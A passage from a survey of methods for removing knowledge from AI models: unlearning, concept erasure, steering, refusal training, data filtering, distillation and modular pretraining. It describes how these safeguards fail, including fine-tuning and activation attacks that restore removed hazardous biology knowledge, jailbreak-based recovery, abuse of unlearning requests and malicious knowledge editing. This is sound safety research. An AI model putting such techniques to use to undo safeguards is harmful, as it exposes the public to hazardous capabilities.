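Concept erasure has the most precise threat model of the five, and perhaps the narrowest. LEACE's proof covers linear classifiers on the data used to fit the eraser. He et al. point out that a standard linear classifier trained on those same data will have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) This check therefore doesn't show whether the erasure holds on new data.

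Non-linear classifiers can still recover a concept after erasure, which a developer relying on the proof might not expect. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) applied several earlier erasure methods to representations from the language model BERT, then trained non-linear classifiers on the results. Even with the best of those methods, the classifiers predicted gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points better than chance. The researchers' own method, Obliviator, reduced the classifiers' accuracy to about chance, but it also lost some of the other information in the representations and could only be tested on particular classifiers.

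It also matters what the attacker knows already. In the hospital example, where a collapsed lung is much more common among patients with a chest tube (80% against 20%), someone who knows only the diagnosis can guess who has a tube with an AUROC of

$$0.5 + \frac{0.8 - 0.2}{2} = 0.8$$

so no change to the X-ray representations could hide the tube from this person completely. It also makes the usual check misleading. When He and colleagues attacked real X-ray representations treated with LEACE, they did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. This could suggest that the representations leaked nothing extra, although they still revealed tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

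*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates steering on an unusually broad set of 15 measures, including resistance to prompts that try to bypass safeguards, but none involves an attacker with the weights. Such an attacker would find circuit breakers harder to leave out than steering, because circuit breakers change the weights themselves. Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers against attacks on prompts, on the numbers that represent the input, and on activations, but not against further training. They called the attack on the input numbers "unrealistically strong". That may be true for a company's private model, but anyone can download Llama 3 8B, one of the models they tested.

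Refusal tests look only at a model's replies, so they can't measure knowledge that the model has but doesn't reveal. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) trained linear classifiers on a model's activations to predict the answers it gave when jailbroken. The classifiers could predict many of these answers, so a low attack success rate is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

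### Four measures of damage

Side effects are the loss of abilities or answers that the developer meant to keep. Which side effects the developer finds in the pest model depends on the tests they run. Accuracy on the retain set would show whether the model can still answer questions about the other 990 documents. Specificity would show whether it still gives the right diet for a different pest. A general exam such as MMLU would test it on law, history and mathematics, and a test of needless refusals would show whether it now refuses to answer harmless questions about gardening.

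A model can do well on some of these and badly on others. RMU halved one model's score on MMLU's virology questions but lowered its overall MMLU score by only one point, because virology is a small part of the exam. A general exam can also miss deliberate damage. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) used ROME to put misinformation into Llama 3 8B, and none of the four general scores it reports fell by more than 1.3 points.

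Steering seems to affect mainly the behaviours that exams don't test. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), reasoning scores changed by less than 2% whichever behaviour the researchers steered. But effects on social behaviour and moral judgement exceeded 10% in Llama 3.1 8B, and suppressing refusals made models more sycophantic. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) therefore measures how steering one behaviour changes each of 67 behaviours, from coding help to replies to sensitive requests.

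Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grew as steering became more effective, so a comparison at one strength can favour whichever method was applied more weakly. Across all the strengths they tried, no activation steering method produced more of the target concept than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage.

Side effects can be the purpose of an attack. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attacker who wants a model to lose knowledge that they have no right to remove. They submit legitimate removal requests for other subjects whose representations overlap with that knowledge, and rely on the side effects to damage it. The attacker needs access only to the removal request form, so the usual levels of access don't cover this case.

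### ConceptGuard: the same concept in harmless use

None of the four measures directly tests whether a model can still use a concept for harmless purposes after it stops using it for harmful ones. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, August 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, with 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples covering 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. The harmful replies come from an existing dataset, where GPT-3.5 wrote them. For each one, GPT-5 wrote a harmless request and reply about the same concept.

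Kale and Harris fine-tuned models on both halves and applied four unlearning methods to remove the harmful half. An AI judge scored how harmful the replies to harmful requests were, and how helpful the replies to harmless ones were. Contextual separation is the helpfulness score minus the harmfulness score. They also trained two reference models from the original Llama. One learned only the harmless half, like a retrained reference. The other, the safety-trained model, learned the harmless half plus a short refusal for every harmful request. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

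| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Safety-trained | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

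Gradient ascent brought harmfulness back to its original level but made the model less helpful than before any fine-tuning. The other three methods kept much more helpfulness, but their models remained more than twice as harmful as the original Llama.

The safety-trained model beat every unlearning method on separation, but the comparison isn't fair enough to show that developers should use refusal training instead. The safety-trained model's training data contained a refusal for every harmful request, and the test questions closely resembled that data. The model also started from the original Llama, so it never learned the harmful replies that the unlearning methods had to undo. Kale and Harris offer it as a reference, not a recommendation, and they did not test whether any of the models had lost a capability. Even the best model in the table may partly be refusing to answer, because Meta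 had already trained the original Llama to refuse.

Larger models may make the problem easier, at least for RMU, whose separation score rose from 0.26 in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 0.53 in one with 32 billion. Results for particular concepts didn't carry over between models. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen, and among the three worst for all four on Llama. Different AI models wrote the harmful and harmless halves of the data, so a method could tell them apart partly by style.

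### Several defences on one model

A developer might train a model to refuse, later reduce its biases, and then receive a request to delete someone's data. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the team behind ROME) tested what happens when one defence follows another. They used two defences for safety (DPO and CAT, a form of adversarial training), two for privacy (NPO and RMU) and two for fairness (Unbias and an edit that subtracts a bias-related change from the weights). They applied every ordered pair of defences with different purposes to six models of one to eight billion weights, making 144 combinations.

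Their main measure is the share of the first defence's benefit that the second one reverses:

$$\text{share reversed} = \frac{\text{risk after both} - \text{risk after the first}}{\text{original risk} - \text{risk after the first}}$$

DPO lowered the rate of harmful replies in Llama 3.2 1B from about 65% to 46.7%. NPO then raised it to about 51%, reversing 23% of the improvement. When NPO followed CAT instead, the rate fell from 29.5% to 25.9%.

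In 57 of the 144 combinations, the second defence achieved its own aim but weakened the first. Adversarial training was especially damaging to fairness. In all six models, CAT reversed between 19% and 72% of the gains from either fairness defence. The order also mattered. In Llama 3.2 1B, applying RMU after DPO reversed 31% of DPO's safety benefit, but applying DPO after RMU did not reduce RMU's privacy benefit. Most models' MMLU scores changed little, so a developer who checked only for general damage would have missed these effects.

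Meng and colleagues examined the models' activations in 11 selected cases. In the eight where protection weakened, the second defence pushed activations against the first defence's change. In the other three, it pushed them further in the same direction. Penalising opposed changes during the second round of training removed the loss of protection in six conflicts, and the second defence kept at least about 97% of its own benefit. This is encouraging, but six cases are few. Meng and colleagues also ran each of the 144 combinations only once, so another run could produce a different count.

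Conflicts were rarest when a privacy defence came first, occurring in 9 of 48 combinations. This does not show that unlearning lasts, because the researchers measured privacy by how well the model could still predict the forgotten answers, and none of the later defences was designed to bring those answers back.

### Harmful abilities from harmless knowledge

All these tests start with a list of things the model should no longer know or do. Barez and colleagues argue that for dangerous capabilities no such list can be complete. A single fact can be fairly self-contained, but a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields, and each may be harmless by itself. A model that has forgotten every description of a security exploit might still be able to work one out from basic programming concepts, and removing those concepts too would ruin it as a programming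 assistant.

Li and colleagues assumed the opposite when they designed WMDP. An attack needs several components, so removing knowledge of some of them should make the whole attack harder. Who is right depends on whether the model can work out the missing components from what it still knows. It couldn't work out that farmers use vinegar against an invented pest, because nothing else it learned implies this, but it might well work out a fact that follows from general chemistry. A model that reasons better could work out more. Barez and colleagues argue mostly from principle and don't report an experiment in which a model rebuilds a removed capability this way. WMDP can't settle this either, because its questions test components one at a time.

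When someone can name a dangerous combination of concepts, it may be possible to remove only the combination. Anilkumar, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship-Aware Safety Unlearning for Multimodal LLMs*, give the example of a child drinking wine, where the child and the wine are each fine separately. They tested their method on a harmless substitute, a child eating a hamburger, in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The match between such images and their captions fell sharply, while the scores for related harmless pairs hardly changed. Training only against the unwanted combination damaged the separate concepts more. The experiment was small and doesn't address combinations that nobody has thought of.

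Editing researchers have a test for a simpler version of the problem. *ThinkEval* (2025) measures whether a model's remaining facts still imply the one an edit replaced. If an edit removes "barley" from the pest model's answer but leaves the fact that the pest lives only on the grain brewers malt for beer, a user can reach "barley" in two questions. The test requires a known answer and a known chain of facts leading to it, and a tester may have neither for a dangerous capability.

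Removing more knowledge to close off these routes can make a model less safe as well as less useful. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them. Li and colleagues accept that unlearning could hurt defenders as much as attackers, and suggest giving the public the unlearned model while approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, get the original. This requires the developer to keep control of the original weights.

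## Suppressed or removed: what recovery tests show

Suppose a developer has stopped the crop-pest model from mentioning vinegar. A researcher trains the model a little further, and it mentions vinegar again. Researchers often conclude from such results that the knowledge never left the model. Their argument is:

1. If a method had removed the knowledge, the treated model would regain it no faster than a model that never had it.
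2. Treated models regain it much faster than that.
3. So the method suppressed the knowledge and did not remove it.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but testing them requires the right comparison model and a way to tell whether a model has recovered old knowledge or learned it again.

### Faster than which model?

A good language model can learn a new fact from very little text, so fast relearning alone doesn't prove that the fact was still in the weights after unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with measuring relearning time.

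Related knowledge could explain some of the speed of recovery. A model trained on material about insects, farming and household acids should learn the vinegar method faster than a model trained on none of it. The comparison model must therefore lack only what the developer wanted to remove. If the request covers 10 of the 50 documents about the pest, the right comparison is the retrained reference. It still gives "barley" as the pest's food, so quick recovery of "vinegar" might count against the removal method, but quick recovery of "barley" would not.

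Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison with small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained one model on English and Korean text and another on only the English text. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages were almost identical to those of the English-only model. Its outputs suggested that it had completely unlearned Korean, but when the researchers trained both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model. They got the same result with multiplication and division.

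The researchers also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model, and this copy learned Korean about as slowly as the original. Imitation therefore doesn't explain why the bilingual model learned Korean faster, so its old weights must have given it a head start. This is a problem for benchmarks such as TOFU, because a model can match the reference model's outputs and still retain what it was supposed to lose.

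However, a head start in Korean could reflect a general ability to process Korean text rather than knowledge of any particular fact. The experiment shows that something useful survived, which is enough to worry a developer who wants to remove a skill, but someone who wants to delete a fact needs a more specific test.

### Retraining on some facts, testing on others

Training a model on the forgotten facts may teach it those facts again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on the rest. If a developer tried to remove everything about the pest, a researcher could retrain the model on the fact that it eats barley and then ask how farmers get rid of it. The fact about barley doesn't reveal that farmers use vinegar, so a correct answer must come from what the weights already contained.

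They also define what removal would mean. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $\theta$ the model's weights and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, and the training text had said so, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. The definition works only for answers that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

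Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B on the years of historical events, on general exam questions, and on a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They applied gradient difference, RMU (the method that scrambles activations) or training on wrong answers, and kept only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material. Then they retrained each model on 628 of the forgotten facts and tested it on another 157. The recovery rate is

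$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods. This rate does not correct for guessing, but doing so would lower it only a little. If the original model scored 65%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57% for the unlearned model after recovery. If guessing alone would score 25%, the unlearned model would have regained about 80% of the original's accuracy above chance.

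Deeb and Roger made RMU so aggressive that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, yet retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material. The need to protect the rest of the model therefore does not fully explain why the methods failed.

Results differed for invented birthdays, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%. Real removal would give a similar rate, since a model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining. Facts learned in fine-tuning may be easier to remove because fine-tuning changes a model only superficially. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts and then remove them, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for pretrained knowledge.

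To check that their test could find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger hid some on purpose. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays didn't change. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

A high recovery rate is thus strong evidence of suppression, but a low rate is weaker evidence of removal, because exposing some facts might not expose the others if the method hid each fact in a different part of the model. The test also can't be used for a skill such as programming, because it is hard to divide a skill into pieces that reveal nothing about each other.

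### Unlearning compared with refusal training

If unlearning only suppresses knowledge, it should fail much like refusal training, which doesn't try to remove any. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* tested this by applying RMU, negative preference optimization (NPO) and refusal training with DPO to the same model, Zephyr 7B. The researchers tried to recover the lost biology knowledge through further training, changes to activations, removal of selected weights, and adversarial prompts. They scored the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, so a refusal could not hide a correct answer.

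| Accuracy | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, before recovery tests | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| WMDP biology, best recovery in the main comparison | – | 64.7% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| WMDP biology, read from intermediate layers | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| MMLU, before recovery tests | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

Before the recovery tests, no one could tell from the WMDP scores which model had merely learned to refuse. In the tests, all three models regained a lot of accuracy, and the RMU model regained all the accuracy it had lost. The NPO model was the most resistant, but longer training on text that excluded the hazardous material fully restored its score too.

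That last result matters because WMDP partly measures skill at taking multiple-choice tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. A model that recovers to 47% may therefore have regained little more than this skill, while one that recovers to 64% has probably regained knowledge as well.

When the researchers translated the activations of intermediate layers directly into answers, they got more correct answers from the DPO model, which was trained to refuse, than from either unlearned model. (The paper's table gives 48.2% for DPO and its text gives 56%, but both are higher than the figures for RMU and NPO.) However, hard-to-read activations are a poor sign that knowledge has been even partly removed from the weights, because RMU left the least readable knowledge in the activations and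 was the easiest to reverse.

### Later confirmations and one exception

Later studies compared treated models with models that had never learned the material, which early relearning tests had not done. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia, some of them without its biology articles. They applied RMU to a model trained on everything, then trained all the models on biology text. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens to reach the level of an untreated model, while models that had never seen the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million. This is direct evidence that treated models relearn much faster than models that never had the knowledge.

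O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breakers, which also work by disrupting activations, quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) that a little further training also undid most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.

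Sondej and Yang (2025) argue in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that training on one fact can bring back another because unlearning usually breaks something more general than its target. A model can become less likely to say that Paris is the capital of France because unlearning has damaged its representation of the word "capital". In their measurements, the update that unlearned this fact also worked against "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. Further training on any text about capitals can then repair the damage.

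This explanation attributes fast relearning partly to related knowledge, but it doesn't support the claim that unlearning removed the fact. Repairing the concept of a capital can restore the answer "Paris" only if the model still connects Paris with France.

Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, tries to break only that connection. Before each update, it filters out the patterns that many of the forget texts have in common, so that the update mostly affects what is specific to each fact. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with a version of Deeb and Roger's test. After retraining on other facts, accuracy was still well below its original level. The reduction was more than 30 times as large as with circuit breakers, with a thirtieth of the damage to general performance. (The first ratio is so large partly because circuit breakers achieved almost nothing that lasted.)

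The result depended on doing very little damage. In 50 other unlearning runs, retraining did not restore what the model had lost before its error on retained text rose by 0.1%, but it usually restored anything lost after that. Sondej and Yang found this threshold by trial and error, so it may differ for other models.

CIR is the best evidence so far that fine-tuning can remove pretrained facts, but the test could miss facts that CIR only hid. Because CIR alters each fact separately, it might also hide each one separately, and retraining on some would then not reveal the rest. The forget set also consisted of sentences written from the test questions, so a developer would need to list the facts to be removed, which is much harder for a whole field of knowledge.

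### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid having to remove knowledge by never teaching it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues did this for knowledge related to biological weapons, training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They compiled a list of terms from hazardous-biology papers and searched the training documents for them. More than 90% of the documents contained at most one of the terms and were kept without further checks. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped all the others, 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In another version, they used a small classifier in the last stage of training to check the documents with two or more terms, and kept those classified as harmless.

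The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They still substantially resisted relearning after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, over ten times as much as the best earlier defences could withstand. Further training on Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge. The main exception was an attack on activations that raised scores on multiple-choice questions. It did not work when the model had to judge each answer separately, so the researchers suspect that it made the model better at answering multiple-choice questions without recovering any biology knowledge.

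Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, so it adds little computation for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, but it cannot remove anything from a model that has already been trained.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using knowledge that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that the models could answer easily with the summary of a relevant paper, and the filtered models did well when given the summaries. Adding circuit breakers made them much worse at using the summaries, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination withstood further training and supplied text used together. Someone who already has the right document may not gain much from the model. Because filtered models can use supplied text, a company that controls access could connect one to a database of sensitive research for approved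 users only.

Filtering also depends on finding the right documents. According to Shilov and colleagues, a classifier from the O'Brien study caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A filter that flagged fewer documents would discard less of the harmless biology but let more dangerous text through.

### Copying a treated model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues found a way to get some of the benefits of data filtering for a model that has already been trained. In distillation, a new model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher has knowledge that never affects its outputs, the student cannot learn it. The researchers therefore applied an ordinary unlearning method to a model and distilled the result into a model with random weights. The student relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly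 than the teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the treated model and letting it repair itself by imitating its undamaged version. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{treated}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. With $\alpha$ at zero, nothing changes. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at one, the student starts from random weights. Higher values of $\alpha$ made the unwanted skill harder to recover but required more training to repair the rest.

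At its strongest setting, this method, called UNDO, made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining takes. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires labels for all of it.

Those results come from small models and from skills that are easy to separate, such as Korean from English. On WMDP, the researchers used Gemma 2 2B and could run distillation on only 0.015% as much text as the original training used. UNDO made relearning slower, but the model's MMLU score dropped by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well.

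Distillation also passes the teacher's faults to the student. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep, compared with 80% for MaxEnt, and distilling the RMU teacher worked less well. A teacher that still reveals some of the unwanted knowledge would probably pass that on too.

### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

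A developer can train a model on dangerous text but control where the model stores what it learns. In the method introduced by *Gradient Routing* (2024), text on the unwanted subject mainly changes one reserved part of the network during training, and the developer then deletes that part. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers reserved some neurons for 20 words related to virology. After they deleted the neurons and retrained the model on virology, its prediction error was still 0.182 higher than before on hazardous biology but only 0.032 higher on general text.

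Shilov and colleagues made the separation stricter. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved part of the model, which was 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads in each layer. They also trained the model on some of the other text with the reserved part switched off, so that the model would not depend on that part. After they deleted it, the model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as the most strictly filtered model and seven times as many as the RMU model.

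The main advantage over filtering is that the method can still work when some labels are wrong. Once the reserved part has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change that part too. In an experiment with stories in English and Spanish, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens. The method also slowed learning in general. In the Wikipedia experiment, it needed about 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same quality on other subjects.

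Shilov and colleagues' largest model had only 254 million weights, too few for a meaningful WMDP score. Roland and colleagues trained models with up to five billion. They added a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. A developer can switch the modules on or off in any combination, so a single training run produces 16 versions of the model. Filtering the training data would require a separate run for each version. A company could give virologists a version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it. If it published the weights, it could delete the module first.

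At every model size, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering out its subject. When half the training text had no labels, modules worked much better than filtering. With the relevant module switched off, the model predicted text on the removed subject about as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. The 60% figure is partly due to ordinary English, which accounts for much of what makes a virology paper predictable.

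A simpler design added a small adapter for each subject to a core model trained on filtered text. It did almost as well when the labels were complete, but the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once.

There is less evidence on recovery here. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on about half a million tokens per subject, compared with the 300 million O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect more training to bring back some of the knowledge. They also don't know whether later stages, such as refusal training, would blur the separation. Some subjects may be impossible to separate because they overlap too much with knowledge the model needs.

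### Pristine Models: removable concepts in images

If developers leave every picture that contains a gun out of the training data, the model also can't learn about light, shadow and texture from those pictures. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) try to preserve that learning. They use a language model to split each restricted picture's caption in two. For a dark assault rifle on sand, one part mentions only the rifle and the other mentions a dark object on sand. Each part goes to its own branch of the image model's attention layers. After training, the developer detaches the branch that learned about rifles.

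In a toy version, the digits 0 to 4 were allowed and 5 to 9 were restricted, and only restricted digits appeared in thick strokes. With the restricted branch detached, the model could draw a thick 4, which was absent from its training data, but no longer drew a 9.

The largest experiment used a dataset of about 12 million captioned images and restricted 11 categories, including weapons and copyrighted characters. About 38% of the images fell into at least one of them. The table shows how often each model produced a restricted concept on request, and how well it followed harmless prompts on two benchmarks:

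| Model | Restricted concept produced | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 56.42% | 84.21 | 5.59 |
| Trained on allowed images only | 5.87% | 79.30 | 4.79 |
| Pristine, restricted branch detached | 13.29% | 82.31 | 5.02 |

The Pristine model recovered more than half of the quality that filtering lost on the first benchmark and over a quarter on the second. But it produced restricted concepts more than twice as often as the filtered model, so some of that knowledge had reached the parts of the model that weren't removed. These tests used only prompts, so they don't show how quickly further training would restore the rest.

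The developer also has to know what to restrict before training begins. Sundara Rajan and colleagues tried adding the branches to a finished model and retraining it on all the original data. On a smaller test with 1,000 kinds of object, this version also almost never produced a recognisable restricted object. But it got 0.40 on a combined score for realistic allowed images and unrealistic restricted ones, compared with 0.57 for a model that had the branches from the start. The researchers suspect the new branches had relearned some of the restricted knowledge to fit the network around them.

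## Why the communities developed apart

The five communities test for different things partly because they have different origins. Privacy law and computer security shaped unlearning. Research on language and on images shaped editing and concept erasure, and worries about dangerous AI shaped representation engineering. Refusal training developed mainly at the companies that run chatbots.

### Where each community started

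Cao and Yang presented the first unlearning paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2015, and Bourtoule and colleagues presented SISA there in 2021. Security researchers usually start from an attacker, and Cao and Yang described two. The first infers private data from a system's answers. In earlier research, such an attack had inferred six book purchases per user, with 90% accuracy, for over a million users of the cataloguing site LibraryThing. The second attacker adds misleading examples to the training data. Both kinds of harm involve particular records, so it was natural to define success as a model that had never seen those records. The tie to privacy law persists. In the call for papers for STMUS (2025), a workshop on secure unlearning, compliance with privacy regulations appears before the removal of undesired knowledge.

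Model editing is harder to assign to one field. Its best-known methods change facts in language models, but researchers presented them at general machine-learning conferences, such as ICML in 2022 and ICLR in 2023, rather than at language-processing ones. Its tests draw more on language processing. One standard dataset, zsRE, is a question-answering benchmark, which helps explain why editing researchers judge a method by the model's answers.

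Linear concept erasure has clearer roots in language processing. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability research, describes how language processing researchers studied the geometry of word embeddings and then trained small classifiers, called probes, to find out what linguistic information a model's activations contained. When probes are the usual way to detect information, a failed probe is the obvious sign that the information is gone. Ravfogel and Elazar, who had helped develop iterative nullspace projection, published further work on erasure in a computational linguistics journal in 2021.

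Image erasure came from computer vision. Rohit Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2023, and a follow-up at another vision conference in 2024. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a 2025 survey of image erasure, still separates the field from unlearning, which it associates with privacy law.

Representation engineering came from AI safety. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper that named the field, directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Much related work on the insides of models first appeared on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. According to LessWrong's entry on machine unlearning, that topic is traditionally connected with privacy and the EU's data protection regulation, though it is partly relevant to interpretability.

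Refusal training is associated with AI companies more because of what they do than because of any one founding paper. Meta trained Llama 3.1 to refuse before releasing it, and Anthropic publishes refusal rates for its models. But university researchers developed direct preference optimization, one of the methods used in refusal training.

### How separate are they?

No published study appears to measure how often these five communities cite one another. The closest studies cover other groups. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) built a citation graph around papers from two language-processing conferences to study the influence of interpretability research, and *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks* (2024) did something similar for explainable AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) mapped papers by similarity and found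 that language processing had relatively weak connections to other subfields, while machine learning and computer vision overlapped considerably. This would fit a gap between linear erasure and image erasure, but the map is too coarse to show whether one exists.

The direct evidence comes mostly from remarks by researchers who tried to work across the communities. Li and colleagues, who tested editing methods for unlearning, observed that most technical papers on unlearning don't use editing methods as baselines. They also noted that gradient ascent and gradient difference came from work on image classifiers. Researchers who wanted language models to forget facts had therefore borrowed methods from a different kind of model, and most hadn't compared them with methods designed to change facts in language models.

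Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, likewise found editing, unlearning and model compression "largely developing independently", and said there were few comparisons because there was no standard code. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, report that researchers often study fine-tuning and steering in isolation, under different assumptions and with different tests. All three papers proposed ways to connect separate areas of work, so the researchers had some reason to emphasise the separation. Still, the papers describe different gaps and don't contradict one another.

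Labels can also cause researchers to miss relevant work. *Machine Unlearning: A Comprehensive Survey* (2024) searched databases for "unlearning" or "machine unlearning", found 972 papers and kept 261. The search would have missed a paper on deleting phone numbers with model editing unless that paper used the word "unlearning".

### Two communities that met late

Saphra and Wiegreffe document a similar split among researchers who study how language models work internally. Language-processing researchers had been publishing such studies since at least 2016 and held their first dedicated workshop in 2018. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, to distinguish it from methods that highlight the important pixels in a picture. In 2021 his group turned to language models, which others were already studying with much the same goals.

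The newcomers differed more in culture than in methods. Many worried that AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and a few opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Many language-processing researchers didn't know this community existed.

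When the two groups met, the older one complained that the newer one was reinventing its tools. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the language-processing workshop, welcomed the paper by Zou and colleagues on representation engineering but wrote that it failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. By then, whether work was labelled "mechanistic" had little to do with its technique. One popular guide classed activation patching (replacing some of a model's activations to see what changes) as mechanistic and credited it to the paper that introduced ROME, but classed ROME, which relies on activation patching, as not mechanistic.

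This history is useful but partial. Much of the evidence for the clash comes from social media posts, and Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community. They also sorted papers by their authors' backgrounds and contacts, which makes a social divide easier to find. Their account covers parts of representation engineering, editing and linear erasure, but almost none of unlearning or refusal training.

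### Safety and ethics

Research on removal is divided between AI safety and AI ethics. Erasing gender from a hiring system's activations is a typical ethics problem, and removing knowledge about weapons is a typical safety problem, although the mathematics can be similar.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research by mapping co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, leaving out people with only one paper. It found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group. It also found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when the group labels were shuffled at random.

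They also concluded that the links between the fields depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5% were on 88.1%. (The abstract attributes the second figure to 5% of papers, but the results count authors.) Shuffling the field labels still gave 52.9% and 86.4%, so most of the concentration arises because a few people write papers with many others, whichever field they are in. Removing the 50 best-connected authors cut the top 1%'s share to 13.2% in the real network and 14.1% in the shuffled one. The data are therefore better evidence that the fields are separate than that the links between them are unusually fragile.

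The study is also limited because co-authorship doesn't show who reads whom, and because it left out preprints, which matter a lot in AI safety. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had used keywords from both fields, so many of them did not belong purely to one field.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) included preprints and examined the content of papers. An AI judge classed 95.4% of 3,555 safety and ethics papers as disengaged from the other field. However, a paper on a narrow technical problem may have no reason to discuss the other field.

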